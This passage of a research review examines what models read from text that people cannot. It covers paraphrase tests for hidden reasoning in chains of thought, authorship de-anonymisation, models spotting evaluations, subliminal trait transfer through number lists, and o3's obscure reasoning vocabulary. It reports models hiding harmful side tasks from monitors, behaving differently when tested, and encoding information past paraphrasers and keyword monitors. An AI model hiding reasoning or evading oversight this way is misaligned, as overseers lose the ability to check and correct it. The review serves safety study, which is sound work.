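This test has no section in the contents of two later Anthropic reports, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) and the *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Both list other tests of the chain of thought, including how well the model can control what it writes there. A paraphrase test would have been useful for Mythos 5, whose reasoning Anthropic describes as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

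### What a null result can mean

Anwar and colleagues credit Roger's test with measuring how the text affects the model's performance instead of looking for suspicious text. The test therefore doesn't need a collection of text known to be innocent, and it could reveal a signal that no statistical analysis of the words would find. But they object that it can't detect a signal that survives paraphrasing, because both copies would then learn from texts that contain the signal and their scores would match. Their own measure, the gap between two readers of the same text, doesn't require a paraphrase.

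How much information survives paraphrasing depends on how the paraphraser chooses its words. In the office where Ann always writes "begins" and Ben always writes "starts", a paraphraser might turn every "begins" into "opens" and every "starts" into "commences". The verb would be new but would still give 1 bit about the writer. If the paraphraser used "opens" for both, or picked between the two at random, the verb would give none. If it kept the distinction three times in four and reversed it otherwise, 0.19 bits would remain. Roger gave his paraphraser rules that standardised the style and let it choose words with some randomness. Both should remove information. He inspected the results but did not measure how much information remained.

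A stronger paraphraser removes more of the wording but is more likely to damage the meaning. In one of Roger's examples, the model works out a correct value and pauses to double-check it, but the paraphraser rewrites this as a statement that the value is wrong. Such errors would tend to lower the accuracy of the copy trained on paraphrases, so a small gap is more convincing evidence against encoded reasoning, but a large gap would not prove that reasoning is encoded.

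Mathematics is an easy case for paraphrasing. When Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 paraphrase answers, a model acting as judge rated the mathematics answers almost as highly as before, but performance on a varied set of general instructions fell by 8%. They expect paraphrasing to do more harm in tasks where exact wording matters, such as poetry. All three tests of Claude models used mathematics, so they don't show what the wording contributes when a model plans, writes code or carries out a long task.

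The two copies could also score the same because neither had learned to use the signal. Picking up another model's habit from about 10,000 examples may be hard, even if the original model relies on it after far more training. When Roger and Greenblatt tried to teach GPT-3.5 to use information in its wording, with 2,000 examples and a very simple scheme, it failed to do so accurately in two of six attempts. Running the whole test on a model known to depend on its wording would help check for this problem, by showing whether a gap appears.

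Roger points out that encoded reasoning might have helped the original model discover good methods during training, and that the retrained copy would then learn those methods from the plain-language paraphrases. In that case, equal accuracy would show that the retrained copy doesn't need encoded reasoning, but not that the original model never used it.

### From "survives paraphrasing" to "readable"

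What counts as meaning here depends on a model, as in Sivan and Tsodyks's study of stories. Losing the information that the paraphraser did not preserve made no meaningful difference to performance, so Anthropic infers that most of what the reasoning model uses on mathematics tasks is likely understandable to humans.

That inference requires the paraphraser to keep only what a person could follow. A paraphraser may copy a technical term or a private abbreviation because it looks important, and the model can still use it even if a person doesn't know what it means. The more jargon the reasoning contains, the weaker the inference. Researchers could test the inference by asking people to explain individual steps from the paraphrases, or to predict what the model will do next.

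A paraphrase test also can't detect information that a model encodes in the meaning of its text, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. Roger was more worried about this than about information encoded in the wording, although he guessed that current models did little of either.

The test also cannot show what a model leaves out of its reasoning, and a person who understands every word can still miss what was omitted. Anthropic warns that although Mythos Preview probably does not encode its reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know. In a separate test, for example, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task alongside its main one without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The model referred to the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

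### How much can survive a paraphrase

The share of a signal that paraphrasing removes is the least reliable number in this kind of test. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tried to measure what remains. They found that, under the right conditions, paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 limited even the best schemes they could build for hiding information to an average of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

For comparison, answers from Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the study, had about 615 bits of entropy per kilobyte on general instructions, so 3 bits is about half a percent of the total. But the 3 bits are per kilobyte, so a 100-kilobyte chain of thought could hold 300 bits. Roger and Greenblatt therefore proposed paraphrasing at several points during the reasoning, so that little information could build up between paraphrases.

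The figure is not a bound for today's models. People designed the schemes, and the strongest model they used was GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt warn that a more advanced model might find strategies that people would not think of, if it were trained for long enough with penalties for answers that looked abnormal. Their formula for the number of bits also makes the estimate too low, because it treats a message as completely scrambled unless the reader recovers all of it, though two other formulas gave similar results. The estimate may instead be too high for what models of the time could manage alone, because some of the schemes relied on programs that a model could probably not run internally.

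The quality of the paraphraser is a harder problem. The paraphraser must be too weak to recognise a hidden message, which it might then preserve, but must understand the text well enough to reword it without damage. GPT-3.5 was close enough to GPT-4 in ability to do this for school mathematics. If the strongest models become much more capable than the best trusted paraphraser, rewording may reduce accuracy too much to be useful. Roger and Greenblatt expected this difficulty with computer code, where a paraphraser often can't tell what it can safely change unless it understands the whole program.

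## What models can tell about a text's writer

Readers can use a text to infer things its writer never stated, such as the writer's identity. Authorship suits measurement because the right answer is usually on record, so nobody has to judge it, and the number of candidates determines how many bits there are to learn. Researchers can also give a person and a model the same text and the same list of names, so authorship is one of the few questions with data on something close to the gap between human and model readings.

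### Five names and an abstract

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, made this comparison with scientific papers. In double-blind review, the experts who assess a paper aren't told who wrote it. Each reader saw a paper's title and abstract with the names of one real author and four other people who worked on similar topics. Readers gave each name a confidence score.

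Twenty graduate researchers in machine learning judged five papers each and ranked the true author first 11% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model whose training data predates the papers, did so 42% of the time. Identifying the author among five equally likely names requires log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. By Fano's inequality, 42% accuracy means that the model had at least 2.32 − 0.98 − 1.16 = 0.18 bits of information about the author.

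The result depends heavily on the choice of wrong names. When Gloire and Mitra drew the other four people at random from all fields, the model's accuracy rose to 69% and the minimum to 0.79 bits. Much of what a model can use here is therefore the paper's topic, which any reader can see, combined with knowledge of who works on that topic.

These researchers did worse than guessing, since someone who picked names without reading the abstract would be right 20% of the time. In 100 independent guesses, a score of 11 or lower would occur only about once in 80 experiments. The same pattern runs through the whole ranking, with people putting the true author last in 39% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

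Perhaps people favoured names they recognised, and the wrong names were more famous. The scoring could also have made people look worse than they were. A participant who suspected one person might have given the other four a score of zero, and the analysis might then have ranked the true author below the other names tied at zero. The description of the method doesn't mention ties.

Taken literally, 11% accuracy carries some information, because anyone who knew that these researchers' first choices were usually wrong could bet against them and gain 0.04 bits per paper. It is safer to treat the human result as no better than chance. If people got no information from the abstracts, the reading gap is at least 0.18 bits, but 100 judgments with an unexplained bias are weak evidence of that.

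People and the model also judged different papers: people saw only machine-learning papers, while the model judged more than 12,000 from many fields. For each paper, Gloire and Mitra listed candidate authors, starting with the most likely, until the names covered half of the model's confidence. The list included the true author for about 66% of medical papers but only 58% of computer science papers, so the model probably did somewhat worse than its average on the kind of paper people saw. Gloire and Mitra also acknowledge that senior scholars who know a research community well might do better than graduate researchers.

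### Naming a writer without a list

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of names to choose from, no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. The largest set of texts was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Nobody had published the reviews or publicly linked them to their writers, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right person for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, for 5%.

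Converting accuracy to bits requires a known number of candidates, which an open-ended question doesn't provide. Suppose the writer is one of 4,096 equally likely reviewers (the real number was 3,342), which means 12 bits of uncertainty. An accuracy of 55% then gives at least 12 − 0.99 − 5.40 = 5.6 bits. Each doubling of the assumed number of reviewers would add about 0.55 bits to this minimum.

For 2,000 of the reviews, Desai and colleagues also gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, which raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. Reviewers could opt out of the list, and the writers of 16% of these reviews were not on it. When the right name was on the list, the model therefore found it about nine times in ten. If all the listed reviewers were equally likely, the model obtained at least 10.3 of a possible 11.8 bits of information about the writer's identity.

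These minimums don't count the information in the model's confidence. On recent public texts (stories, research papers, published reviews and Reddit comments), Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time. It gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and 87% of those were right, compared with about 7% of the rest.

The study reports no human baseline for naming authors, so the 5.6 bits estimate the model's usable information, not the gap between human and model readings. A conference organiser who knew many of the reviewers might recognise some of them, and most people would probably recognise none, but that is a guess.

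### Familiarity with the writer

Whether a model can name a writer depends mostly on how much it already knows about them. Desai and colleagues showed models only a person's name or username and asked how familiar it was, on a scale from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named the writer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0. On Reddit, its accuracy was 2% for users with no other activity in the same forum over the previous year and 69% for those with more than 500 posts and comments.

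More reasoning helps most with writers who are only a little familiar to the model. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest, although this group had only 19 accounts. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed close to 90% at every setting.

Gloire and Mitra seem to contradict this. They found that the list of suspects contained a paper's most published author 54% of the time and its least published author 52% of the time, and they conclude that the model doesn't rely on prominence. But publication counts may be a poor guide to what a model has learned about someone. Among the ICML reviewers, how often Fable 5.2 recognised a person's reviews had a correlation of only 0.13 with the number of papers they had published, but 0.31 with the number of times their name appeared near the name of a machine-learning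 conference in a large public collection of training text. With only five candidates, a model can also identify an obscure author by ruling out the four people it has learned about.

### Subject or style

A text can reveal its writer through what it says or how it says it, and only the second is wording information. Desai and colleagues tested how well Opus 5.5 could identify authors from the subject alone, using 34 recent papers about language processing. Given five keywords and asked who works on the topic, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it, the figure was 76%. The last increase isn't due only to style, since a full paper also contains more of the authors' ideas and often cites their earlier work.

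Identifying a reviewer depends much less on the subject. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer correctly 28% of the time from the review, compared with 2% from the title and abstract of the paper under review.

Rewriting is another way to separate style from content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the writer's style while keeping the content, then had Opus 5.5 name the writers again.

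| Texts | Named from the original | Named from the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | 41% | 16% |
| Published reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

By a rough estimate, wording accounts for about 60% of the model's successes on the unpublished reviews, but only about 10% on research papers. The estimate is rough because it assumes the rewrites are perfect paraphrases, which they aren't.

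AI rewriting only partly hides who wrote a text, and it works worst for writers the model is most familiar with. Of 34 stories by authors that Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, the model named the writers of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai and colleagues did not test rewriting on the ICML reviews or with Fable 5.2, the strongest model they used, so these results may overstate how much protection rewriting gives now.

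### Human or AI

Knowing whether a person or an AI wrote a text gives at most 1 bit of information. Across 24 public datasets, Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written documents in English. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, did about equally well. If half of all texts were written by people and half by AI, these rates would give about 0.9 bits per text. Gemini 4 Carbon did less well, at 81%, when an AI had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas.

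Most people can tell almost nothing from a text about whether an AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a self-description. They were right 50 to 52% of the time. When both answers are equally likely, 52% accuracy implies at least 0.001 bits of information. In another experiment the study cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

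Lecturers did a little better in a test by Fiedler and Döpke, reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026). They recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones, or about 0.03 bits of information per passage if half the passages are AI-written. Automatic detectors were also only slightly better than chance in that test, and Gemini 4 Carbon read different texts, so the lecturers' figures can't simply be subtracted from Gemini's. *TURING* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because people and software judged texts from the same collection. Two detection tools reached 88% accuracy, clearly above the human readers.

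Averages can also hide large differences between people. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, people who use language models for writing every day can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to the phrases that reveal it. The reading gap on whether AI wrote a text may be close to 1 bit for a novice and much smaller for a heavy user.

Models can often name the company behind an AI-written text. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 labs. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and for 35% of the rest. However, only 51% of the texts it attributed to Anthropic were Anthropic's. The misattributed texts included nearly everything by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Desai and colleagues connect such errors to reports that some labs trained their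 models on Claude's output.

Some of the cues the models cited are purely stylistic and don't affect what a sentence means to a person. In news articles, for example, they associated GPT with leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, and Claude with putting spaces around dashes.

### Recognising a test

Transcripts of a model's work also contain clues about whether the task was real or a test. This matters to overseers because a model that can tell the difference may behave well only when someone is testing it.

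In 2025, Needham and colleagues compared how well people and models distinguish tests from real transcripts, and people did better. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that people scored 0.81 on chats, while the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. On transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, people scored 0.996 and the best model 0.95.

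*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three big labs beat that lab's older ones. Several generations of models have followed since. The transcripts differ from those in the earlier study, so we can't tell from these scores whether models now do better than people.

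The method also affects these scores. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same set of questions about each transcript. Li and colleagues found that this could lower a model's score by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen to suit that model. They also found that how much a transcript of real use looked like a test depended partly on which model had produced it. The choice of model accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, so a reader could score well partly by recognising the model rather than the test.

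### Personal attributes

Language models can also infer facts about a writer, such as age, sex or location. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models were right about half the time on texts that had not been altered to prevent such inferences. That is no better than guessing between two equally likely options, but it is a lot of information if the answer could be any city.

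*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) shows how much a list of options can help. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness, and six models tried to match the answers to the writers. Claude Fable 5 matched the youngest student's answer to its writer in 33 of 36 trials. When it had to estimate the age without options, its estimate was close enough to count as correct only 26% of the time.

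A text's style can also lead models to confident wrong guesses about its writer. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, and DeepSeek V4 attributed the answer to an adult in 90% of trials. Across all three answers, it was right 23% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 88%. If it spread the remaining 12% evenly over the other two options, it would score about 1.6 bits per answer worse than someone who hadn't read the texts and gave each option one third. Lee used only three texts and picked them because they run against stereotype, so the study is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

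Few studies directly compare what people and models can tell about a text's writer. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts, which measures how well people predict the model's inferences, not how well they infer the attributes themselves. In a small pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), three people read seven conversations and predicted what one of the participants had reported about their own feelings, preferences and goals. They were better than the models at identifying emotions but did poorly at identifying what the participant wanted from the conversation. Seven conversations are too few for firm conclusions, but the gap could plausibly favor people on one question about a writer and models on another.

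### Reading skill and stored knowledge

To name a writer, a reader has to notice a habit and know whose habit it is. A new employee may notice that an office note uses British spelling and puts spaces around its dashes, but not know which colleague writes that way. A model that knows everyone's habits could name the writer from the same cues. Usable information depends on both the skill of noticing habits and the knowledge of whose they are, so a gap between the model's reading and the person's doesn't show which of the two the person lacks.

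The evidence suggests that a model's ability to identify an author depends mainly on its prior knowledge of that author. Fable 5.2 never identified the ICML reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, though their reviews presumably contained as many personal habits as anyone else's. Heavy users of AI are good at spotting AI text, which suggests that exposure matters for people too. But stored knowledge isn't enough by itself, since Fable 5.2 needed a lot of reasoning to identify some accounts that were only slightly familiar to it.

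An experiment could separate skill at reading from stored knowledge about writers. Researchers would choose writers whom neither the people nor the model had encountered, give both the same signed samples of each writer's work, and then ask who wrote a new text. Any gap between the people and the model would reflect skill at reading, including the ability to keep all the samples in mind. Repeating the test with well-known writers and no samples would show how much stored knowledge adds. Gloire and Mitra gave their readers only names, so a participant who had never heard of any of the five people had nothing to match the abstract against.

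If a gap exists because people lack knowledge, reference material could help, and a model's explanation may supply some. Desai and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon with web search to check the factual claims in models' explanations for 2,000 of the ICML reviews, and found outside support for 96% of the claims Gemini could assess. A person could use such an explanation to look up the suspected writer's other work and compare it with the review. But the explanation may leave out the cue that led the model to the name.

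## Text that people find meaningless and models can use

Some texts look like noise to people, but models can answer questions from them or pick up new behaviour by training on them. The gap between human and model readings seems largest for these texts, but people can sometimes learn to understand them, and in one well-studied case the model can't read the text either.

### Noisy strings that models can decode

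Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested strings in which words from an ordinary sentence appear out of order among code fragments, foreign words and stray punctuation. For example, one sentence says Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The noisy version keeps "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, but adds "algebra", "dinner" and pieces of code.

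The researchers treated a string as equivalent to the original if language models could translate it back. In a check of two datasets, the translation matched the original word for word in 56% of cases in the first and 66% in the second, and it passed an automatic test of meaning in 86% and 65%. The 65% must be slightly too low, because the 66% of translations that matched exactly also kept the meaning. No human judges took part, so "equivalent" here means only that a model could usually recover the original.

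The first dataset had 100 short facts about made-up companies and people, so models couldn't answer from memory. The second had 100 easy school mathematics problems. Models saw the facts or the problem's story as a noisy string and the question in plain English. As a baseline, Duan and colleagues shuffled the words of the original text and inserted special characters. Two of the seven models had helped to select the strings, so the other five are a better test of whether the strings work in general.

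| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: noisy | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average of all five | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

Models scored 26 or 27 points higher on average with the noisy strings than with the shuffled ones, so the noisy strings hold something models can use beyond the right words in a random order. The original words still matter a lot, because performance was much worse when the researchers kept them out of the strings. A person who saw the string about Carly and the question "How many arms are there in total?" could probably pick out 7, 5 and 14 and guess how they fit together. Nobody gave the strings to people, so the size of the reading gap is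 unknown, and it may be small for a patient reader.

Duan and colleagues also cut the original problems down to the 70% of tokens with the most influence on a model. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of these shortened problems, against 75% with the noisy strings. This comparison makes the strings look more remarkable than they are, because shortening a problem can remove information that no reader could supply. In the example they print, the shortened text has lost the number 14.

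Models can also learn from noisy text. In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 instructions with good answers, shortened the instructions, and trained three base models on either the plain or the noisy versions. A judge model preferred the replies of the models trained on noisy instructions 49.7% of the time. Some of that success came from the answers, which were all in normal English. On a mix of standard benchmarks, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training with plain instructions, 54.7% with noisy ones and 51.6% with none. The noisy instructions therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from plain ones, and about nine tenths for Llama-3-70B.

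Models also improved with practice. After training on noisy mathematics problems, four models solved an average of 31.8% of new noisy problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the plain versions. People might improve in the same way, but no study has tested this.

### What people can work out afterwards

Some evidence on people comes from a related kind of text. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) analysed 208 machine-made prompts of ten tokens each. Each one led Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, to produce exactly the same continuation as a corresponding natural prompt. For example, a natural prompt introducing a magazine critic's verdict produced "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Its machine-made counterpart is mostly gibberish, but contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark.

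About a fifth of the tokens in these prompts could be removed without changing the continuation. The last token nearly always mattered, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation. To study the rest, the researchers tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each one and counted how many left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others were keywords with only a few, often close in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

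The four researchers then used intuition to mark each token as important or not. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. So part of the apparent gap comes from a lack of time and practice, since people who had studied such prompts could identify much of what influenced the model.

They had also seen the continuation, which makes the task a lot easier. An investigator trying to find out why a model misbehaved also has the output, but someone deciding whether to let a prompt through does not. Rakotonirina and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict the output from the prompt alone, a task closer to what the reading gap measures.

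### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model acquires another model's traits by training on data seemingly unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) followed the same design with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*.

1. Tell a model that it loves a certain animal, such as owls. This copy is the teacher.
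2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and keep 30,000 answers that contain nothing but whole numbers below 1,000.
3. Train an unbiased copy of the same model, the student, on these answers without showing it the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, and count how often it names the teacher's.

The student's preference for the teacher's animal rose reliably in both models, and Llama students came to name it almost every time. Beyond numbers, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also found the effect with chemical symbols, random tokens, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that process images, with stronger transfer when there is more training data.

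A reader of the data would see something like "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) says such data shows little or no trace of the trait to a human reader or to a language model acting as judge. A hypothetical example shows how the data could still carry the trait. Suppose an unbiased model writes the number 87 1% of the time and the owl-loving teacher writes it 1.2% of the time. If the two models are equally likely to be the source, checking whether a given number is 87 gives about 0.00007 bits of information about which model wrote it. But 30,000 lists of ten numbers from the teacher would contain about 3,600 copies of 87 instead of 3,000, a difference 11 times larger than chance normally produces. This is consistent with *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), which observes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

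Even a person who counted the numbers and spotted the surplus would know only that something had shifted. Nothing about 87 suggests owls.

### Why the two models have to match

Training turns the shift into a love of owls only if the student starts with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the teacher, or very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues showed theoretically that transfer should be expected when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student, meaning the same model after further training.

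Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step to shrink the square of that difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is proportional to the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

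δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on numbers either moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it is. The same weights also produce the student's answers about animals. If the student had started from different weights, its own matrix K would replace the first J, and the overlap would be ηδᵀKᵀJδ, which can be positive, negative or close to zero.

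The argument covers one small step in which the student matches the teacher's full set of probabilities. In practice, students learn from samples over many steps, often from a teacher that was given an instruction rather than further training. The argument therefore explains why a shared starting point matters, but not how strongly a given trait will transfer.

### Arbitrary quirks or shared meaning

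Researchers disagree about what links the trait to the numbers. It could be meaningful associations, so that a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe think the link is mostly arbitrary quirks of the weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights, which should weaken meaningful associations and add quirks, and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The trait transferred 1.9 times more strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times more strongly in Llama. They ran only one version of this experiment and caution that it doesn't prove quirks are the cause in ordinary models.

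Small edits destroy the signal, which also fits their account. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers destroys it, and later work found that paraphrasing does too.

Zhao and Zhong's results suggest that meaning has some role. They gave teachers one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained in the student. A teacher that liked emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". Over 900 tests, the teacher's own trait gained the most 24.7% of the time, against 3.3% by chance. In 56.4% of tests, at least one related trait gained more than the teacher's own. By Fano's inequality, the answer that gained most in the student provides at least 0.44 of the 4.9 bits needed to identify the teacher's trait.

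Similar traits also shifted the teacher's output in similar ways. In 12 settings with one model, the similarity of two traits' shifts correlated with how much one trait transferred to the other, with coefficients from 0.28 to 0.72. This fits poorly with Hadley and Gultepe's description of the teacher as nearly a random network, in which a prompt about tigers and a prompt about lions need not produce similar numbers. The two are compatible if the mapping from traits to numbers is arbitrary but related traits share part of it.

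A second dispute concerns what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when added to its internal state. When researchers biased the teacher with such a vector, the student always learned it, even if its stated preferences didn't change. Hadley and Gultepe found the same, but they found no such vector in students whose teachers had only received an instruction, even though those students' preferences changed as much or more. The account may therefore hold only for instructions that a steering vector can imitate.

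### A gap in training, not in reading

A model can't detect the teacher's preference for owls by reading the examples. Hadley and Gultepe recount that Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of them into a model's prompt, and the model still couldn't identify the trait. A person and a model both get about zero bits from the examples for the question "Which animal does the teacher prefer?", so the reading gap is about zero.

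The data still contains the information, and training extracts it. How much of it is usable depends on the family of readers, and a model trained on the data is a different reader from one that sees the data in a prompt. An overseer therefore can't solve the problem by reading the numbers more carefully or by having a model read them. The danger comes from training on the numbers, and there is little sign that the same numbers in an ordinary message would pass on the trait.

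### Searching for the signal

Looking inside the model helps only in some cases. Hadley and Gultepe fed the numbers to an unbiased model and found no trace of the animal in its internal state. They then computed the direction in which training on the numbers would push that state. If a steering vector had been used to bias the teacher, this direction correlated with the vector, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama, but the method revealed nothing if the bias came from an instruction. Even when the method worked, it required a list of candidate animals for comparison, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

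*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method, SALVE, for recovering written prompts that can reveal a dataset's subliminal effects before anyone trains a student model on it.

Ordinary prose may be easier to audit than numbers. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied datasets that pass on a bias even after researchers have filtered out every explicit mention of it. They converted each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the corresponding list for clean answers, and looked for the nearest topic in a large vocabulary. This method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which teacher model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Knowing the teacher may have helped because different teachers seemed to express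 the same bias through different words.

An auditor can also examine the student after training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that this works for traits that raise the probability of a particular word. Researchers could locate these traits in the finished model and remove them, but none of the audits they tried on the finished model detected a behaviour that no single word expresses.

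### Strange words in chains of thought

Some reasoning models write passages that people can't follow but that the models themselves read, since each new token depends on the earlier ones. The best-known case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, whose chains of thought contain phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Schoen and colleagues compared o3's vocabulary with web text in 2025. Commenters on *the unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about such reasoning, cite their finding that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more frequent in o3's reasoning. At the upper figure, the word would carry about 16 more bits of surprisal for a reader who expects web text than for one who knows how often o3 uses it. This difference doesn't show whether the word helps o3 solve the problem.

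People can learn what some of the odd words mean. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, follows several terms through part of o3's training. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this, because the words look ordinary. A monitor that searched for "grader" or "reward" would have missed them.

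Other words remain obscure even to experienced readers. Schoen estimates that terms such as "illusions" and "marinade" are close to their English meaning about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to interpret. The estimate is a personal impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese report on a podcast interview.

Some readers may also understand a passage that others can't read. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of the foreign words fitted the sentence, so a bilingual monitor would lose little. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person needs to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language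 the user can't read can score zero for legibility and the maximum for coverage.

### Whether the illegible text does any work

In 2025 Jose reported that several reasoning models often wrote illegible chains of thought. With GPT-4o as the judge, the open model DeepSeek-R1 had an average illegibility score of 4.30 on hard science questions, and 29.4% of its answers scored above 7. A technical fault seems to have caused much of this illegibility. When *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company running the model, the average fell to 2.28 and no answer scored above 5.

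The legible version also got fewer answers wrong, 29% instead of 40%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%. Jose accepted that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning could be worse than legible reasoning and still better than none. The repeat experiment didn't test this. In Jose's own data, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with whether an answer was right.

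Gibberish can persist without being useful. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes random-looking tokens that interrupted a small model's reasoning. They were unrelated to the preceding text, and the model mostly continued as if they weren't there. But when an answer was right, training rewarded the whole text, including any gibberish, which probably made gibberish more likely. The repeated loops in o3's reasoning may be a similar by-product. A co-author of the 2025 study of o3 attributes most of them to later safety training and agrees with critics that they probably do nothing. They still disagree about the subtler drift in meaning, which the co-author expects wherever developers reward only the final result. Critics note that most other companies' models write much more readable reasoning.

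Text can also help a model without giving it any information. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 leading models irrelevant filler tokens on three artificial reasoning tasks. Many did better, by up to 13 percentage points, although the benefit depended on the model and the filler. Filler that is the same for every problem contains zero bits about any particular answer, so the gain presumably comes from the extra computation the tokens allow.

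A drop in accuracy after deleting an illegible passage would therefore not show that the passage held a hidden message. A better test would replace it with an equally long illegible passage from the same model's work on another problem, which keeps the length and strange style but breaks any link between the words and the answer. If accuracy still falls, the original passage probably held something the model was using.

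## What a model's internal state keeps of the wording

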